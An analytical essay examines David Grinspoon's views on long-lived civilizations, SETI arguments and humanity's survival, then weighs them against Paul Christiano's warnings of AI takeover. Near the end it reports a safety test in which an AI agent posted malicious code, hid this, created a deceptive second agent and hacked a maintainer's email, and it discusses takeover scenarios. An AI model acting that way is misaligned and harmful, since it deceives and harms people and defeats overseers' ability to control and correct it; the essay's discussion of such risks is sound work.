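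The average lifetime of a technological civilization, τ, is unknown. The only evidence is the present age of our own, so Kipping and colleagues consider every average lifetime up to some maximum, giving less weight to those that make human survival so far unlikely. They find that a detected civilization is probably older than ours if that maximum is more than about 2.7 times our civilization's age, or only around 300 years if we count its age from the invention of radio. They also assume that a civilization faces the same risk of ending every year. This is a guess, although the lifespans of biological families in the fossil record fit it fairly well.

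The result favours long-lived minds of any kind. Kipping and colleagues explicitly allow the source of a signal to be an artificial intelligence, but its lifetime is the only property of it in their equations. We would be as likely to detect a billion-year-old biological civilization as a machine civilization of the same age. The conclusion that first contact will be with machines also requires the claim by Dick, Shostak and Rees that machines last longest.

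The assumption about detection may not hold for the civilizations Grinspoon describes. If one civilization lasted 1,000 times as long as another but was 2,000 times harder to detect in any given year, astronomers would be only half as likely to find the longer-lived one. Kipping and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion reverses if the total chance of detection falls as lifetimes rise. They doubt that it does, because satellites, space mining and growing energy use should make humans easier to see, and hiding all this would be expensive. But Grinspoon's civilizations would be hard to see even without hiding, because they used less.

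### What minds are made of and how they behave

Dick, Shostak and Rees mainly ask what old minds are made of, while Grinspoon asks how they treat their planet. A machine civilization that kept its numbers steady and looked after a living world would fit all four views. Rees and Mario Livio come close to describing one in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, where they suggest that electronic minds might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. That would also explain why humans have not noticed them.

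However, Rees and Livio do not expect these machines to live on a planet. Electronic minds need no liquid water or air, and might prefer zero gravity for building large structures. Dick likewise thinks the search for post-biological intelligence should extend beyond planets. If they are right, machines could ruin the world that produced them, leave, and last for a billion years. It is unclear whether such machines would count as truly intelligent in Grinspoon's sense. They would have used their knowledge to prolong their existence, which he treats as a mark of intelligence. But they would never have become a lasting part of how a planet works, which organisms confined to one planet must do to survive that long.

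Dick's principle gives machines some reason to spare living worlds. He expects them to keep seeking knowledge, including about young cultures and the different ways these cultures develop science and mathematics. But curiosity would protect these worlds less than need would, since a machine could learn what it wanted from a planet and then use the planet for something else.

In practice, the two sides would start searching in similar places. Rees thinks advanced machines would prefer deep space, but he recommends looking first at Earth-like planets around long-lived stars. Astronomers could examine the same planets for the deliberate changes Grinspoon has in mind.

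### The objection from a single expanding civilization

In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that any species with space travel should have colonized the galaxy within a few million years. Since no aliens are here, they concluded that none exist. Tipler imagined that a single civilization could do this with self-copying machines, which would use local materials to build more of themselves at each star.

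Grinspoon's explanation for the silence therefore requires almost every civilization to show restraint. If 1,000 civilizations had arisen in the galaxy and each had an independent 1 percent chance of expanding without limit, the chance that none had done so would be less than 1 in 20,000. A commenter on the Centauri Dreams article thought it unlikely that a single principle would guide even one advanced civilization for long, because its members would drift apart and want different things. The same search found no reply from Grinspoon.

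Grinspoon could answer that a species that cannot control its growth will wreck its planet before it can reach the stars. That would make expansion less likely, but such species would have to fail every time to rule it out. A civilization that launched one self-sufficient colony before it collapsed could still fill the galaxy through its descendants.

Machines make the objection harder to answer. Rees and Livio say that post-human evolution need not be expansionist because it will not involve natural selection, but natural selection does not require biology. If machines copy themselves and the copies differ in their tendency to spread, those most inclined to spread will become more numerous unless something stops them. To stay quiet, machines would have to limit their copying or police the copies for as long as they lasted. Dick recognizes that roaming machines raise their own version of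 the Fermi paradox, and replies that their psychology may be very different from ours. This is possible, but to resolve the paradox it would have to be true of all of them.

Grinspoon's account is easier to defend if civilizations are rare. If only ten had ever existed in the galaxy, each with the same 1 percent chance of expanding, there would be a 90 percent chance that none had. But their rarity would then be the main reason for the silence, and astronomers would have very few managed planets to find.

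## How he judges the danger of technology

Grinspoon thinks every civilization has to survive a dangerous early period, however common civilizations are. In *Revisiting the Drake Equation with David Grinspoon*, a 2024 StarTalk interview, he described an "unstable, immature phase" that humanity is arguably in now. He said that civilizations that get through it know enough by then not to get wiped out. He guessed that a thousand civilizations exist in the galaxy today, with an error bar from zero to a million. His reasoning treats survival as something a civilization learns once, but a civilization that had mastered its climate could still invent a new technology that it didn't know how to handle.

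### The threats on his list

*How Long Will We Last?* (2016), the print version of his Scientific American essay, orders the threats by how soon people must deal with them. In the next century, people must stabilize the population and build energy and farming systems that do not wreck the natural systems they rely on. Grinspoon is sure that people will give up fossil fuels, but he thinks the speed of the change may decide whether climate disruption causes as much suffering in this century as wars, revolutions and famines did in the last.

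Over the coming centuries, people will need a defence against asteroids and comets, since an object much smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs could devastate civilization. Over tens of thousands of years, they must learn to prevent ice ages, which would end most farming. A few billion years from now, the brightening sun will boil the oceans unless people shade the planet or move it to a wider orbit. Grinspoon (2016) gives much the same list in *A Planet With Brains?*, an essay for the American broadcaster NPR.

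AI is on neither list. That may not mean Grinspoon considers it harmless, because the Scientific American essay also omits nuclear war and engineered diseases, which he almost certainly considers dangerous. The magazine covered nuclear war in a separate comment by the physicist Frank von Hippel. Grinspoon was writing about what a planet's long-term caretakers would have to manage, and most of the threats he lists come from the planet, its star or the number of people living on it.

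Grinspoon had probably come across the argument that AI is dangerous. His suggestions for further reading include *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection with a chapter on AI. The argument was already decades old, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had warned of the "physical extinction of the human race" if people could neither prevent nor confine superhuman machine intelligence.

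A remark about AI on one page of the printed essay comes from Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, not from Grinspoon. The magazine had asked Caves about humanity's chance of surviving the next 500 years, and he thought the odds were good. He dismissed the fear that "our electronic progeny" will surpass people and decide to live without them, saying people could just unplug the machines. His answer assumes that people would notice the danger in time and still be able to unplug them.

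Grinspoon writes in the NPR essay that Earth may have entered "an eon of post-biological evolution". He means that thought now changes the planet as biology did before it, not that machines are replacing organisms. The thinkers in his examples are all human.

### The argument from past escapes

Grinspoon's main historical reason for hope is that humans have nearly died out before and survived. The Scientific American essay cites two episodes. In one, about 75,000 years ago, a change in climate, probably a "volcanic winter," killed most people. In the other, a severe ice age almost wiped out our ancestors before modern humans arose in Africa between 200,000 and 160,000 years ago. He thinks the survivors probably got through by using language to cooperate in new ways.

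The evidence for both crashes is now doubtful. The first was attributed to the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists at Jwalapuram in southern India found similar stone tools below and above its ash, and people at Pinnacle Point in South Africa lived through the eruption without any visible setback. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no severe cooling in East Africa. Humans have low genetic diversity, which suggests that their ancestors were few. But a long period with a modest population, followed by small groups leaving Africa, could explain much of this without a sudden disaster.

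Grinspoon's 2018 figure of a few hundred survivors for the older crisis resembles a proposal by the archaeologist Curtis Marean that a small population sheltered on South Africa's southern coast and lived partly on shellfish. People certainly ate shellfish there, but that does not show how many others were alive elsewhere. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which many researchers assign to early *Homo sapiens*, are about 300,000 years old, so the species probably did not begin with that ice age. No one can show that language saved the survivors either, because speech leaves no fossils.

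Even if both crashes happened, it is hard to say what they prove. Suppose humanity's chance of surviving each crisis was either 90 percent or 10 percent. An outside observer who chose humans in advance and saw them survive two crises would strongly favour the higher figure, because it makes that result 81 times as likely (0.81 against 0.01). But only survivors can look back, so humans are not in that observer's position. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Some hold that our existence still supports the higher figure, and others that survivors can learn almost nothing from having survived.

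Crises that people would have survived either way make better evidence, because someone would have been left to record a failure. The ozone treaty responded to one such crisis, and Holland's 2018 interview with Grinspoon mentions another success, the global cooperation that wiped out some dangerous diseases. These successes show that large numbers of strangers can act together, but a fair count should also include major failures such as decades of rising carbon emissions.

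### Catastrophe, innovation and restraint

Grinspoon is hopeful about the long run but much gloomier about the near future. He told Holland that "the 21st century is a very dangerous time for humanity", and that a good Anthropocene might come only after some period of catastrophe. He thought people may have learned their lessons several hundred or a thousand years from now, some of them "the hard way". The dangers he named were climate change, industrial chemicals, overpopulation and the conflicts these could worsen. He still held this view in January 2023, when he recorded an episode of StarTalk's *Cosmic Queries*. When a listener asked whether humanity could reach a future without money or scarcity, he answered that it was "possible, though not assured", and that the path there would not be smooth.

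His remedy is to combine innovation with restraint, and the Scientific American essay suggests where he would apply each. He wants people to develop a defence against comets, because one could arrive whether or not they were ready. He thinks climate engineering can wait until people understand the climate far better. He seems to weigh the danger of acting in ignorance against the danger of waiting.

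Grinspoon has not applied that test to AI himself, but it would call for a good deal of restraint with the most powerful systems. Their developers cannot reliably tell what goals a system has picked up in training, and they face no emergency like an approaching comet that would force them to hurry. Restraint would be harder to sustain with AI, because a company that slows down may lose business to a rival, while hardly anyone loses money when governments leave the stratosphere alone.

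In the NPR essay, he says he thinks the present gap between influence and control is so unstable because a civilization's growth feeds on itself until control catches up. Awareness can then act as a stabilizing feedback, which, he writes, "merely requires recognizing a problem and acting to fix it". But the fix must also come in time. A civilization that fixes its problems will still fail if the repair takes longer than the damage, just as a thermostat that responded a day late would not keep a house comfortable.

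### Genes, code and learning by exploration

Grinspoon came closest to comparing AI with another technology after his 2017 talk *Earth in Human Hands*, when somebody asked him why people seem more worried about engineers hacking genetic code than digital code. He suggested that people may be more afraid of monsters they can picture than of ones they cannot. He added that people mostly learn "through exploration, not through imagination".

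In the first remark, Grinspoon explains a fear without endorsing it. A deformed animal or an escaped germ is easier to picture than a dangerous program. If that is why people fear gene editing more, their fear is a poor guide to which technology is riskier, and digital code could be the more dangerous one, though Grinspoon did not say it was. He was also asked about software in general, and the Long Now Foundation's summary includes only two sentences of his answer.

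The second remark is more likely a scientist's general opinion about how people learn things than advice to build new technology and see what happens. He said much the same about alien life in the 2024 StarTalk interview, where he expected to learn what aliens are like by going out and finding them rather than by speculating.

The explorations he helps plan are also careful. In the same interview, he explained why NASA was sending the Europa Clipper spacecraft to fly past Jupiter's moon Europa many times before anyone tried to land there. Radiation would soon ruin a craft that stayed close, so this one will take its measurements during brief passes. Scientists also need a detailed map to choose a safe and interesting landing site. People could explore AI similarly by testing each system in isolation before giving it more freedom. But a dangerous AI system might harm its builders, whereas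 a probe that fails at Europa would not.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built his account of existential risk around such cases. Bostrom (2009) defines an existential disaster as one that would cause the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In 2002 he had concluded that people cannot manage these risks by trial and error, because they may not survive the first error, or may no longer be free to try again.

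Grinspoon also writes of "existential risk", but in the NPR essay he calls human history a story of "overcoming existential risk through new forms of cooperation and innovation". His idea that wisdom may follow a catastrophe works for a famine or a flooded coast, where the survivors can change their ways, but not for a disaster that leaves no survivors or permanently takes power out of their hands. He would probably agree, since he wants a defence against comets in place before a large one arrives. He has not said whether AI is a danger that people could learn from afterwards or one that they would have to prevent in advance.

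Paul Christiano classes it with the comets. He is the researcher behind a standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Nobody could then pull the plug, the remedy Caves suggested, because even the US president would be as powerless against them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

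Christiano also described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site. According to Field, it then hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to win over the person maintaining the code, and hacked that person's email. The episode shows that an AI system will sometimes deceive people who stand in its way, but not that it could hold power against governments determined to remove it. For that, Christiano relies on his judgment of how fast AI is improving.

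His judgment deserves weight partly because he used to be less worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

### Whether people could learn in time

The most important disagreement here is about speed. Grinspoon told Holland that the growth of a global outlook is "a generational scale phenomenon", and that the open question is "whether it will happen quickly enough". Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He did not say that the risk would stay at that level, but at a constant 10 percent a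 year, the chance of getting through a 25-year generation without a takeover would be about 7 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would be about 78 percent. Whether Grinspoon's pace is fast enough therefore depends heavily on the annual risk, which nobody can measure.

A search found no statements, signatures or interviews by Grinspoon about the risks of AI since 2023, though it did not cover the full lists of open-letter signatories. AI risk does not come up in either of the two long StarTalk interviews. How he would respond to Christiano can therefore only be inferred.

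His best reply would probably be that people also control how fast the danger grows. Christiano himself proposes restraint. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary that had stolen their methods could get ahead. He also told his interviewer that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. A pause in AI might need the consent of only a few companies and governments, whereas stopping global warming requires billions of people to change their habits.

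Grinspoon could add that societies do not always learn at a steady pace. He told Holland that human affairs, like the climate, can change nonlinearly. Governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987, thirteen years after the first scientific warning but only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. A frightening but survivable accident with AI might produce an agreement just as quickly.

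This reply is plausible, but it depends on luck, because the accident would have to come before the irreversible failure and be clear enough to persuade rivals who profit from carrying on. Christiano admits that few people share his view on a pause. He expects the security repairs alone to take at least months, and possibly six to twelve, which would be up to a third of his three years.
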